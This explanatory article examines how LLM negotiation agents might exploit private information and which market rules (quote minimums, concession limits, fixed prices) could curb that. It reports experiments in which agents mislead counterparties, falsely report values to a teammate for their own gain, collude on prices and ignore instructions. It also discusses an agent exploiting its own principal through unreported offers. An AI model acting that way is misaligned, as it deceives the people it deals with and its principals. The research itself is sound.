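# Autonomous negotiation agents and the power of fixed market rules to limit exploitation

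## Negotiating agents, private information and market rules

A negotiating agent is software that makes and accepts offers for someone without asking them about each step. Large firms use such agents to buy supplies, and shoppers have begun to use them for routine purchases. Many newer agents are LLM agents, which use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to write messages and choose prices. Like people, they bargain with incomplete information. A seller knows its costs and a buyer knows its budget, but neither can see the other's figure. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and exploitation roughly means using it to gain at the other party's expense.

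One way to limit exploitation is to fix rules before anyone starts negotiating. A market could require every buying agent to collect offers from a minimum number of sellers before it buys, or it could limit how much an offer may change. How much exploitation these rules could prevent depends on details that are easy to overlook, so it helps to consider a single purchase.

### One purchase, from request to contract

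Suppose a firm will pay up to 120 for a replacement part that a supplier can make for 40, and each leaves the bargaining to software. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had two LLM agents negotiate with this ceiling and this cost. The offers in the table only illustrate how such a negotiation might run.

| Round | Supplier's agent | Buyer's agent |
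|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks 115 | offers 50 |
| 2 | asks 108 | offers 58 |
| 3 | asks 102 | offers 66 |
| 4 | asks 96 | accepts 96 |

The buying firm and the supplier are the principals, the parties for whom the agents negotiate. Each has a reservation price, the worst price it would still accept. The buyer's is 120, and the supplier's is 40 if it would sell at cost when pressed. The difference of 80 is the surplus, which the price divides between them. An offer is a price that one side proposes and the other may accept. A concession is a move from one's own last offer towards the other side's. The supplier's agent concedes 7, then 6, then 6. The buyer's agent concedes 8 twice and then accepts 96, which is 30 above its own last offer.

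At a price of 96, the buyer gets 24 of the 80 in surplus and the supplier gets 56. Huang and colleagues measure the supplier's share as (p − c)/(m − c), where p is the price, c the cost and m the most the buyer would pay, which is 56/80, or 0.70, here. Any price between 40 and 120 would have left both principals better off than no contract, and the two reservation prices give no reason to choose 96 over 60 or 110.

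So a lot depends on what each agent knows or can work out about the other side. In the experiment, the supplier's agent always knows its own cost, and Huang and colleagues vary what else it knows. In the first condition, it learns nothing more. In the second, it gets a vague hint that the buyer is in a hurry. In the third, it gets confirmation that the buyer is in a hurry and has no other supplier. In the fourth, it gets that confirmation and also learns the buyer's ceiling. An agent that knows the ceiling can be certain that the buyer can afford a price of 115, while an agent that doesn't has to guess.

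Agents can also mislead each other about what they know. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty and credulity in LLM bargaining, describes a seller with a true price floor of $1.29 that offered the good at $1.95, about 51% higher, and called this a "fair price".

Huang and colleagues also give their agents a deadline. If the two sides have not named a common price within ten rounds, there is no transaction. Delay can reduce profit well before a deadline. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) multiply each side's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, the buyer's profit of 24 in round four is worth 24 × 0.9³, or about 17.5, in round-one terms.

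MacKie-Mason and Wellman (2006), in *Automated Markets and Trading Agents*, divide a transaction into three stages, which are connecting (finding someone to trade with), dealing (negotiating the terms) and exchanging (carrying the terms out). The firm's request and its agent's search for suppliers are part of connecting, the table shows dealing, and delivery and payment are exchanging. A rule requiring a certain number of sellers mostly affects the search, and a limit on concessions affects the negotiation.

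### Who uses such agents in 2026

Procurement is the clearest case. Pactum, which sells negotiation software to large buyers, says of its own product that more than 50 global enterprises run $55 billion of spending through it. It names Walmart, Honeywell, SUEZ and Linde among them and credits Honeywell with over 2,500 autonomous negotiations. The frequent claim that Walmart bargains with thousands of suppliers this way also seems to come from Pactum, since Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) attributes it to the company's website. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the logistics research centre MIT CTL, describes Walmart negotiating replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval.

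Fortune (2021) explained that Pactum targets the "long tail" of supplier contracts because each is too small to deserve much attention from a negotiating team. Without an agent, many of these contracts would presumably not be negotiated at all. Liang and Xu also list Boeing and BP as customers of rival procurement vendors, and mention Accio, a service of the Chinese retail group Alibaba whose agents negotiate prices with suppliers.

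Consumer agents are newer, and most of what firms have announced is about shopping more than bargaining. Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), a transcript of remarks to investors, describes putting weekly household purchases "on autopilot". CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that in October 2026 the retailer announced a gateway that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini search its products and complete purchases. An agent that buys at a posted price can compare sellers, but it doesn't negotiate with them, so there are no concessions for a rule to limit. Consumers' agents do bargain with each other on a small scale. Liang and Xu describe Project Deal, a demonstration in which employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents trade their real personal belongings without human intervention during the negotiations.

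### Instructions, limits and market rules

"Get three quotes before you buy" could be a line in a prompt, a check in the buyer's software or a condition of trading in a marketplace. People call all of these rules, but they differ in whom they bind and in what happens when an agent ignores them.

An instruction in a prompt is text that the model reads along with everything else, and some models follow it less reliably than others. Liang and Xu's prompt, which they call the agent's mandate, told both sides to reject any offer that would lose money. One party still accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models they tested, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest models.

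A principal can have its agent's limits enforced outside the model, so that they apply regardless of what the model writes. Pactum states that the client's team sets "the strategy, the limits and the approvals". Walmart's new Agent Profiles let a shopper approve each transaction or set a spending limit. A Lithuanian news report, TV3.lt's *Pirks už jus, bet su jūsų nustatyta riba*, gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples of such limits. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a paper on procurement agents, recommends enforcing price caps outside the language model because instructions like the one above sometimes fail. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a deal that would have lost them money, despite knowing their own value or cost, and safeguards blocked every attempt.

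Limits of this kind address the asymmetry between a principal and its own agent, which arises because the principal cannot watch every step the agent takes. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) centres its analysis on this difficulty. Such limits do little about the asymmetry between buyer and seller. A cap of 120 would stop the firm's agent from paying 125 but would let it pay 119, which gives the supplier 79 of the 80 in surplus. The survey *SoK* (2026) makes a similar point about payment standards for agents: authorization protects the agreed terms of a payment but not the process that produced them.

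A market rule binds every participant. MacKie-Mason and Wellman give the example of an ascending auction in which each bid must exceed the previous one by a specified increment, a rule that no bidder can opt out of by writing a different prompt. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) applies the idea to software by expressing negotiation protocols as constraints on the messages agents exchange, which is one of several ways to enforce such a rule.

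Retailers' terms of access resemble market rules because they apply to every visiting agent, but the retailer that writes them is also the seller, and the terms need not restrain its own prices or claims. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers deciding how, or whether, to admit shopping agents. Walmart can block agents that break its rules, while Amazon, as TV3.lt reports, blocks outside shopping agents and promotes its own.

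Neither Pactum's description of its customers nor CNA's account of Walmart's tools mentions a required number of sellers or a limit on concessions that would bind both sides. Current deployments show directly that firms and shoppers delegate purchases within limits, but they provide evidence about the two market rules only by analogy.

### What a designer of rules can control

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules would lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome. Rauba and colleagues note that the designer cannot control the parties' private information or their actions, and so has to work through the rules of the game. MacKie-Mason and Wellman define a mechanism as the actions each participant may take, together with a procedure that turns those actions into an outcome, such as who gets the part and for how much. Suppose a designer wants the part to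 change hands whenever the buyer's ceiling exceeds the supplier's cost, at a price halfway between them. If the ceiling is 120 and the cost is 40, that price is 80. But both figures are private, so the procedure has to rely on what the agents report, and a buyer that reports a ceiling of 90 while the supplier truthfully reports 40 pays only 65. This rule is therefore not incentive compatible, the economists' term for a mechanism in which each party does best by reporting its true value or cost.

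### The two rules and what their wording leaves open

The two rules are more limited than a full mechanism. They restrict the actions agents may take and leave the price to the parties.

A minimum comparison count requires a buying agent to obtain offers from at least n sellers before it buys. A bounded concession limits how much a party's offer may move, in one round or in total. If p(t) is the party's offer in round t, the per-round limit is |p(t) − p(t−1)| ≤ d and the total limit is |p(t) − p(1)| ≤ D, where the market fixes d and D. This differs from an auction's bid increment, which sets the minimum amount a bid may move.

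With n = 3, the firm's agent would need offers from two more suppliers before it could close at 96. The rule has to define what counts as an offer. A list price copied from a website takes almost no effort to obtain, while a price that a seller has agreed to after four rounds of haggling takes time on both sides. The rule also has to specify whether to count a refusal, a quote for a slightly different part, or a quote that has expired by the time the agent buys, and whether two companies with the same owner are two sellers. Offers must also be separable from commitments, so that an agent that has to collect three does not end up buying three parts. *Parallelism or Concession?* recommends distinguishing tentative from binding actions in any case. The definition requires only that the agent obtain the offers, so the agent may gather three and take the most expensive unless the market adds a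 further condition.

The largest open choice for the bounded concession is whether the limit covers acceptance. If d = 10, every offer in the table complies, because no agent's offer moves by more than 8, but acceptance takes the buyer's agent from 66 to 96 in one step. Existing experiments define acceptance differently. In Huang and colleagues' design, each side posts a price and the deal closes when the prices match, so an agent accepts by making an offer, and a limit on offers would cover it. Liang and Xu have their agents signal acceptance in a separate field, which a limit on offers alone would not cover.

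If the limit covers acceptance, the buyer's agent cannot accept 96 in round four and has to make another offer. If both sides keep conceding at their current rates, the buyer's agent offers 74, the supplier's asks 90, the buyer's offers 82, and in round six it can accept 84. That price is 12 lower than before, but this doesn't show that the rule is beneficial, since agents that knew about the limit would probably open and concede differently. The total form is more restrictive. With D = 30 and the same opening offers, the supplier's agent can never ask less than 85 and the buyer's can never offer more than 80. The two parties can then trade only if acceptance is exempt from the limit, in which case either agent can accept the other's offer. Otherwise they lose a surplus of 80.

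The market also has smaller choices to make, such as whether to set the limit as a percentage of the last offer. A 10% limit would let the supplier's agent move by 11.5 from its opening price and the buyer's by only 5. The formulas above restrict retreats as much as concessions, but a market might prefer to restrict only one of them. If an agent breaks off and starts again, the market could let it set a new p(1) or hold it to the old one. None of these versions limits the opening offer, so an agent that expects to move only a little can start at any price.

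## What it means to exploit an information asymmetry

An agent that knows something its counterpart doesn't can use that knowledge or ignore it. Huang and colleagues define exploitation by comparing the two cases. Let π describe how the agents behave when agent i acts on its privileged information, and let π′ describe how they would behave if it had no such advantage. Agent i exploits the asymmetry if

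U_i(π) > U_i(π′) and W(π) < W(π′),

where U_i is agent i's own gain and W is collective welfare. The agent has to come out ahead because of what it knows, and the group as a whole has to come out behind.

Which cases count as exploitation depends on W, which Huang and colleagues leave general. In a market, the natural choice is total surplus. In the earlier purchase, this is 80 at any price the two sides agree on. If the supplier learns the buyer's ceiling and raises the price from 80 to 115, it gains 35, the buyer loses 35, and W does not change. The second inequality fails, so by this definition the supplier has not exploited the asymmetry, although this is probably the first example anyone would think of.

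### When total surplus falls

Total surplus falls when using an information advantage causes some deals to fail. Suppose buyers always accept a price of 80 but accept 110 only 70% of the time. By asking 110, the supplier raises its expected gain from 40 to 49 (0.7 × 70). The buyer's expected gain drops from 40 to 7 and the expected total drops from 80 to 56, so both inequalities now hold. The supplier gains from the higher price as long as buyers accept it more than 57% of the time, so it can profit while destroying a lot of surplus.

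Delay has a similar effect even if almost every deal closes. Liang and Xu had a buyer with private information about demand negotiate with an uninformed seller. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and this delay lost them between 21% and 34% of that surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. These figures measure the loss from slow bargaining in general and don't show that one side caused it by exploiting the other.

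The third way to lose surplus is to trade the wrong things. In one experiment in *Who Should Know What?*, two agents exchange units of two resources that they value differently, so the terms affect the total gain as well as how it is divided. The paper calls a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while reducing both the other agent's gain and the total. This is close to Huang and colleagues' definition, applied to a single offer. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents that knew only how the other ranked the resources swapped two units of each and reached the maximum total. When they knew each other's exact values, one got two units for one, and the total fell to 75% of the maximum.

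That example is not typical of Claude Sonnet 5, whose average rose from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum when both agents received the exact values. GPT-6 Sol's average fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, and extractive counteroffers became more common. Because both agents had the values, the experiment shows what agents do with knowledge of the other side, but it is only indirect evidence about what happens when one of them lacks that knowledge.

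### Counting an unfair division

If raising the price from 80 to 115 is to count as exploitation, the definition needs a further element. One possibility is to choose a W that falls as the division becomes more unequal. For bargaining over a single good, *Who Should Know What?* uses

W = 4(m − p)(p − c)/(m − c)²,

where m is the buyer's ceiling and c the seller's cost. With a ceiling of 120 and a cost of 40, W is 1 at a price of 80, 0.84 at 96 and 0.23 at 115, and it is zero if there is no deal. This assumes that an equal split is the ideal, which a supplier with large fixed costs might dispute. It also mixes two problems, since a low average can result from lopsided prices or from failed negotiations, and the paper reports agreement rates separately for this reason.

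The other possibility is to drop W and require only that some other party loses, so that U_i rises and U_j falls for at least one j. Huang and colleagues come close to this in their verbal definition, which mentions a worse outcome "for other agents or for the collective objective". This version seems more useful for judging market rules because it covers a price that only moves surplus between parties and requires no view about the ideal split. A market designer can still measure the loss of total surplus separately.

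It does require a clear idea of π′, the situation without the advantage, which could be one where neither side knows the other's reservation price or one where both do. *Used Car Salesbots?* includes both. Buyer and seller agents running on the same model bargained over cheap household goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round both named a price, and if the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each of five models ran 80 trials in each of four conditions: both agents knew the other's reservation price, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did.

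With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the seller got 48% of the surplus when both sides were informed and 47% when neither was. When only the seller was informed, it got 29%, less than under either baseline and the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. With Qwen3.5-9B, the choice of baseline matters more. The seller got 42% when only it was informed, about the same as when both sides were (43%) but much less than when neither was (60%).

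With all five models, informed agents got less than half the surplus, whether they were buying or selling, and at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. According to the paper, informed agents got the smaller share because the uninformed agent started with a high demand and the informed one conceded towards it. An agent that knows the other side's limit may therefore fail to exploit it. Relying on this failure would be unwise, though, because fine-tuning the agents for profit made them stronger, less honest bargainers.

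### A supplier that knows the buyer's ceiling

Huang and colleagues obtained a different result in an experiment where the supplier is always the potential exploiter. They ran two blocks of negotiations. Block A uses the familiar ceiling of 120 and cost of 40, and Block B uses 150 and 70, so the surplus is 80 in both. Each block has the four information levels described earlier, which Huang and colleagues label as follows:

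| Level | Conditions | What the supplier's agent knows besides its own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A1, B1 | nothing |
| Weak | A2, B2 | a hint of urgency |
| Moderate | A3, B3 | confirmed urgency and no other supplier |
| High | A4, B4 | all of the above and the buyer's ceiling |

The buyer's agent doesn't know that the supplier has this information. The supplier's agent chooses its opening price and speaks first in each of up to ten rounds. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out that posting the first price may help a seller by anchoring the negotiation, which means pulling later offers towards that price. Anchoring could raise the supplier's share at every level, but it would not by itself explain differences between levels.

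The supplier's share of the surplus, (p − c)/(m − c), peaked at 0.56 in Block A and 0.68 in Block B, both at the high level. These shares correspond to prices of about 85 and 124, while an equal split would give 80 and 110. According to Huang and colleagues, a supplier in this position opens just below the ceiling and tries to capture almost all of the surplus by making only a symbolic concession. But the buyers kept 44% and 32% of the surplus.

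More information did not steadily increase the supplier's share. The weak hint slightly lowered it in Block A and raised it in Block B. At the moderate level in Block B, the agreement rate fell to near zero. Huang and colleagues describe a supplier at this level that opens very high and plans to concede very little, while the buyer's only real defence is to bluff about having alternatives. A supplier that knows only that the buyer is desperate can ask for more than the buyer can pay. Negotiations at the high level may have gone better because the supplier knew the buyer's ceiling and could avoid this mistake.

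Neither result clearly satisfies the formal definition if W is total surplus. At the high level, the supplier gained, but every deal that closed still produced the full surplus of 80. In the collapse, total surplus fell, but the supplier also lost its sales. The result at the high level counts as exploitation if a loss to the buyer is enough.

The evidence is thin. Huang and colleagues ran each condition three times, for a total of 24 negotiations, and with three runs an agreement rate near zero almost certainly means no deals. Their measure also excludes failed negotiations and deals at exactly the buyer's ceiling, which would be the most one-sided deals of all. The records of which runs reached agreement use a separate set of group names, and according to a figure caption, the data don't establish how these names match conditions A1 to B4. Readers therefore can't use those records to confirm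 that the collapse happened in B3.

*Used Car Salesbots?* has far more trials, so it deserves more weight on whether untrained agents can profit from knowing a price limit. But its uninformed agents knew the range from which the other side's limit was drawn, and its buyers were not in the weak position of Huang and colleagues' buyer, who was in a hurry and short of suppliers. Huang and colleagues' supplier may have gained as much from that weak position as from knowing the buyer's limit.

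### Hard bargaining, deception and skill

A hard bargainer asks for a lot and concedes little, whatever it knows about the other side. Suppose a supplier's agent opens every negotiation at 115, learns that this buyer's ceiling is 120, and refuses to move. This is exploitation if the agent would have come down to 90 without knowing the ceiling, but only hard bargaining if it would have refused anyway. Both cases produce the same offers, so they can't be distinguished in a market where only offers are visible. An experimenter can distinguish them by rerunning the negotiation without giving the agent that information.

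Deception means misleading the other side, and it can occur with or without exploitation. A supplier that knows the ceiling can ask 118 without saying anything false. Conversely, the informed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* misled their counterparts and still did badly. A language model scored their honesty on a scale that includes 0 for outright lies, 1 for misleading but technically true statements, 2 for withholding information without lying, and 4 for helping the other side against one's own interest. When one side was informed, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role.

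A bluff by the weaker party is an awkward case. Suppose a buyer with no alternatives claims to have another supplier, and the real supplier believes it and cuts its price from 110 to 80. The buyer has used something only it knew to gain 30 at the supplier's expense. Under the broader definition, this is exploitation, even though it led to an equal split.

Skill is harder to separate from information. A better negotiator may get a better price with the same facts, and this is not exploitation of an information asymmetry. The case is less clear if the better negotiator works out the other side's ceiling from the pattern of its offers, because the two agents started with equal knowledge but one knows more by round five. Two experiments with unequal models help show how often the difference matters and where it comes from.

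### Unequal models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on the market mentioned earlier, in which 69 employees let agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style, and their answers became their agent's instructions. Each person had a $100 budget. The agents traded in four parallel versions of the market. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus versions led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

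In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across all four versions. On average, Opus sellers received $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 with a Haiku agent and $65 with an Opus agent. These average differences were all statistically significant, but Anthropic notes that the price estimates could overstate the model's effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

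The participants mostly didn't notice the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the balanced midpoint, they rated individual deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus outcome and 11 preferred the Haiku one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on its chance of selling, or on prices after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. This was a pilot among colleagues at one company, and the market was not especially competitive.

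In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used simulated purchases and a wider range of models. They compiled a list of 100 real products, from electronics to vehicles and property, and ran negotiations over a sample of 50. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Each of the nine models acted as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

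Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of having a weaker agent by taking negotiations between two DeepSeek-R1 agents as a baseline and replacing one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen2.5 models. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline, and weak sellers received prices 7% to 14% lower. The sellers' profits would fall by a larger percentage, because profit is only part of the price.

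Weak sellers seem to risk larger losses than weak buyers, but part of the gap probably comes from the study's design. Buyers in the baseline got only about 6% off the retail price, so weak buyers could not do much worse without paying more than retail. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and the effects may differ in size for current models.

A capability gap is not in itself an information asymmetry. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the seller always knows its cost and the buyer always knows its budget, so replacing one model with another changes the result without changing what either side knows at the start. But a weak agent can create an asymmetry by giving information away. Some buyer agents told the seller their budget when asked, despite an instruction not to reveal it unless necessary. The seller then exploited this by aiming for that figure, even when it was above the retail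 price, and the buyer accepted.

A different asymmetry arises if people don't know how good their agents are. Project Deal's participants could not tell that Haiku had cost them money. A trader that knew which model it was facing could use this, for example by conceding to strong agents but not to weak ones. That would be exploitation in the strict sense, while an Opus agent that negotiates better with everyone is just more skilful.

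### Which direction each rule addresses

A buying agent can exploit suppliers, a supplier's agent can exploit the buyer, and an agent can exploit its own principal. Liang and Xu's buyer could exploit the seller because it knows more about demand. Huang and colleagues' supplier exploits the buyer.

An agent exploits its own principal if it uses something the principal can't see, such as an offer it received and never reported, to benefit itself or the company running it. A shopping agent whose provider earns commission from certain sellers would have a reason to do this. An agent that loses its principal's money through incompetence, and gains nothing from it, is not exploiting the principal. For example, GPT-3.5 agents exceeded their budgets in 6.25% of Zhu and colleagues' negotiations and Qwen2.5-7B agents in 11.76%, and buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first affordable price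 instead of pressing for a better one.

The closest experimental evidence comes from another of Huang and colleagues' simulations, in which one drone could see the value of every location and had to report these values to a second drone. The agents' instructions put the team's score first and their own second. In eight runs, 72 of the first drone's 128 reports were false. In one case, it reported a location worth 2 as worth 0 and a location worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone went to the location worth 1, and the first took the better one. The team's total of 3 was still the best available, so the false reports only moved credit from one drone to the other, much as a higher price moves surplus from buyer to seller. A teammate is not a principal, but the experiment shows an agent misreporting to its own side when it stands to gain.

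None of these experiments imposed a minimum number of sellers or a limit on offers, so they bear on the two rules only by analogy. The minimum comparison count mainly addresses exploitation by suppliers. If a supplier knows that the ceiling is 120, but the rule leads the buyer's agent to a second supplier offering the same part for 65, the buyer has no reason to pay the first supplier more than 65, and knowing the ceiling is of little use. Huang and colleagues' buyer was so vulnerable because it had no alternatives, and a second offer would provide one. This protection depends on sellers competing, and in another of Huang and colleagues' simulations, sellers sometimes kept prices high together.

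The same rule strengthens a buying agent against a weak supplier. The buyer's agent has now seen several prices, while each supplier may know only its own. A small supplier that depends on the buyer's orders might go down to 45 because it can't tell how good the competing offers are. If it would have held out for 64 after seeing the rival offer of 65, the difference of 19 is exploitation, and the rule helped make it possible. The drop from 115 to 64 is ordinary competition, because the buyer could have got it by showing the supplier the rival offer. This is a reason to use the case where both sides know the competing offers as the baseline. Otherwise every discount a shopper gets by comparing prices would count as exploitation.

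Comparing offers can also help a principal supervise its own agent, if the principal sees the offers. It helps less if the agent chooses which sellers to ask, because an agent that favours one supplier can collect the other offers from more expensive sellers.

The bounded concession restrains whichever party moves most, whether or not that party is better informed. A supplier that opens at 118 because it knows the ceiling and then barely moves complies with any limit. A limit would slow down agents that concede too readily, such as Zhu and colleagues' weaker sellers and, if the limit covers acceptance, their buyers with generous budgets. It would therefore do more to protect principals from their own agents' poor bargaining than from exploitation by an informed opponent. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, where the informed agents gave up more than half the surplus, a limit on concessions might even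 have protected the informed side.

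## What any trading rule can achieve when both sides hide their limits

Exploitation starts with a limit that one side can't see. The most thorough remedy would therefore be a rule under which both agents report their true limits and the part is sold whenever the buyer's ceiling is above the seller's floor. Splitting the difference between the two reports fails because a buyer can lower the price by understating its ceiling. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when neither party can be sure a deal exists, every other rule fails too unless somebody outside the trade pays for it.

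### Four properties and a theorem

Suppose each party reports its figure to a coordinator, which decides whether the part changes hands and what the buyer pays. A designer would like this procedure to have four properties:

- Incentive compatibility means that each party does best by reporting its true figure. The Bayesian version requires this only on average over the other party's possible figures, assuming the other party is truthful. The dominant-strategy version requires it whatever the other party reports.
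- Voluntary participation means that a party that knows its own figure, but not the other's, never expects to lose by taking part.
- Budget balance means that the supplier receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- Efficiency means that the part changes hands whenever the buyer's ceiling exceeds the supplier's cost, and not otherwise.

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that the buyer's ceiling and the seller's cost are drawn independently from two overlapping ranges, and that any figure within each range is possible. Each party knows the odds for the other's figure but not the figure itself. Under these conditions, no procedure has all four properties, even if it only has to be incentive compatible in the Bayesian sense.

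The result covers haggling as well as formal reports. In any negotiation where each agent's strategy is the best reply to the other's, a coordinator could ask both parties for their figures and then play those strategies for them. Lying to the coordinator would amount to playing a different strategy in the original negotiation, which neither party had a reason to do. Truthful reports therefore lead to the same outcome as the negotiation. Economists call this the revelation principle. So if both agents play best replies and either can walk away, ten rounds of messages can't beat the best truthful procedure, with or without a limit on concessions.

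### Why the money runs out

The conflict comes from the cost of keeping each party truthful. A buyer with ceiling m can copy the report of a buyer with a slightly lower ceiling, m − ε. It would then trade as often and pay as much as that buyer, but value each trade ε more. To prevent this, the rule has to leave the first buyer better off than the second by at least ε times the probability that the lower report leads to a trade. These differences add up from the lowest possible ceiling to m.

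Let the ceiling m and the cost c each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with ceiling t trades whenever the cost is below t, which has probability t. The buyer's expected gain must then be at least

∫₀ᵐ t dt = m²/2,

which averages 1/6 over all ceilings. By the same argument a supplier with cost c needs at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. So the two parties need 1/3 between them.

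The trades themselves don't create that much. The surplus d = m − c has density 1 − d between 0 and 1, so efficient trade yields an expected surplus of

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The shortfall is 1/6, and this is the smallest subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite find would make efficient trade possible.

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the buyer pays the supplier's reported cost, the supplier receives the buyer's reported ceiling, and the subsidy covers the difference. A party's report affects whether it trades but not its own price, so it can't gain by lying. For the replacement part, the buyer would pay 40, the supplier would receive 120, and the market would have to cover the remaining 80. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this deficit as the cost of keeping both efficiency and truthfulness.

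Giving up voluntary participation would also work. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier mechanisms by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that are truthful, efficient and balanced, but leave some parties expecting a loss. A firm might accept such a mechanism if it joined a marketplace for a year, before knowing its ceiling for any particular purchase, and couldn't withdraw from individual trades. An agent that can decline each deal, as most can, would leave whenever it expected a loss.

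### What is left without a subsidy

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed a double auction in which both parties submit sealed prices and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the supplier's ask. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, agents played up to six rounds of much the same game.

Suppose the supplier asks a = (2/3)c + 1/4, so that its asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it wins a few more deals, each worth m − b. But it also pays half of the increase on every deal it was already winning, meaning all those with asks between 1/4 and b. The best bid balances the two effects:

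m − b = (b − 1/4)/2, so b = (2/3)m + 1/12.

Against a buyer that bids this way, the supplier's best ask is the formula assumed at the start, so the two strategies are best replies to each other. (The formulas matter only for parties with some chance of trading.) The bid reaches the ask when m − c ≥ 1/4, and the expected surplus is

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64.

The agents capture 84% of the surplus that efficient trading would produce. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other unsubsidised procedure does better in this case.

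Suppose ceilings and costs for the replacement part can range from 0 to 160. A buyer with a ceiling of 120 bids about 93, a supplier with a cost of 40 asks about 67, and they trade at 80. If the supplier's cost is 90, it asks 100, which is more than the buyer bids, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 30.

The simplest alternative is for the market to fix the price in advance at 1/2, or 80 on this scale. The parties can only accept or refuse the price, so they have nothing to misreport. They trade when m ≥ 1/2 ≥ c, which happens a quarter of the time. The average ceiling in those cases is 3/4 and the average cost is 1/4, so the expected surplus is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

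The table adds two cases in which the supplier makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the supplier doesn't know the ceiling, its most profitable price is (1 + c)/2.

| Rule | They trade when | Probability of trade | Expected surplus | Buyer's part of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | m − c ≥ 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 9/128 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | m ≥ 1/2 ≥ c | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Supplier names the price | m ≥ (1 + c)/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/24 |
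| Supplier names the price and knows m | m ≥ c | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

Only the last row is efficient, and there the buyer gets no surplus. A designer who looked only at total surplus would be happy for suppliers to learn every buyer's ceiling.

A coordinator can stop agents from misreporting and still keep the double auction's 1/64 advantage over the fixed price. By the revelation principle, it can run a truthful version of the double auction, which trades when the reports differ by at least 1/4 and sets the price at (m + c + 1/2)/3. But the truthful version works only if neither side knows more than the odds about the other's limit. Suppose the supplier has learned that the ceiling is 120. It can report a cost of 80 instead of 40, which raises the price from 80 to about 93. With the fixed price, knowing the ceiling doesn't help the supplier. In a market where limits might leak, as in Huang and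 colleagues' experiment, that robustness could easily be worth giving up the 1/64.

A trading rule can remove the gain from misreporting, but without a subsidy some trades are lost. It also can't remove the advantage of private information without some drawback. Under a fixed price of 80, a buyer with a ceiling of 150 keeps 70, much of which it would probably lose if it had to bargain with a supplier that knew its ceiling.

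All this assumes that whoever sets the rules is trying to benefit the parties. Myerson and Satterthwaite also derive the most profitable rule for a broker who controls the only channel for trade. With the same odds, the broker lets the parties trade only when the ceiling exceeds the cost by at least 1/2. The expected surplus falls to 1/12, and the broker takes half of it. A marketplace that writes the rules for other people's agents has a similar reason to restrict trade, and so does a buyer that writes the rules. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024), in *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design*, find that the best symmetric auction for the buyer calls for lower quality than is efficient, to limit what suppliers earn from their private information.

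### How much a fixed price can lose

*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) cites a proof that if a trading rule is balanced and voluntary, and makes truthfulness each side's best strategy whatever the other side reports, it must be a fixed price or a lottery over fixed prices. The paper also reports that the best fixed price always achieves at least about 0.738 of the greatest possible welfare.

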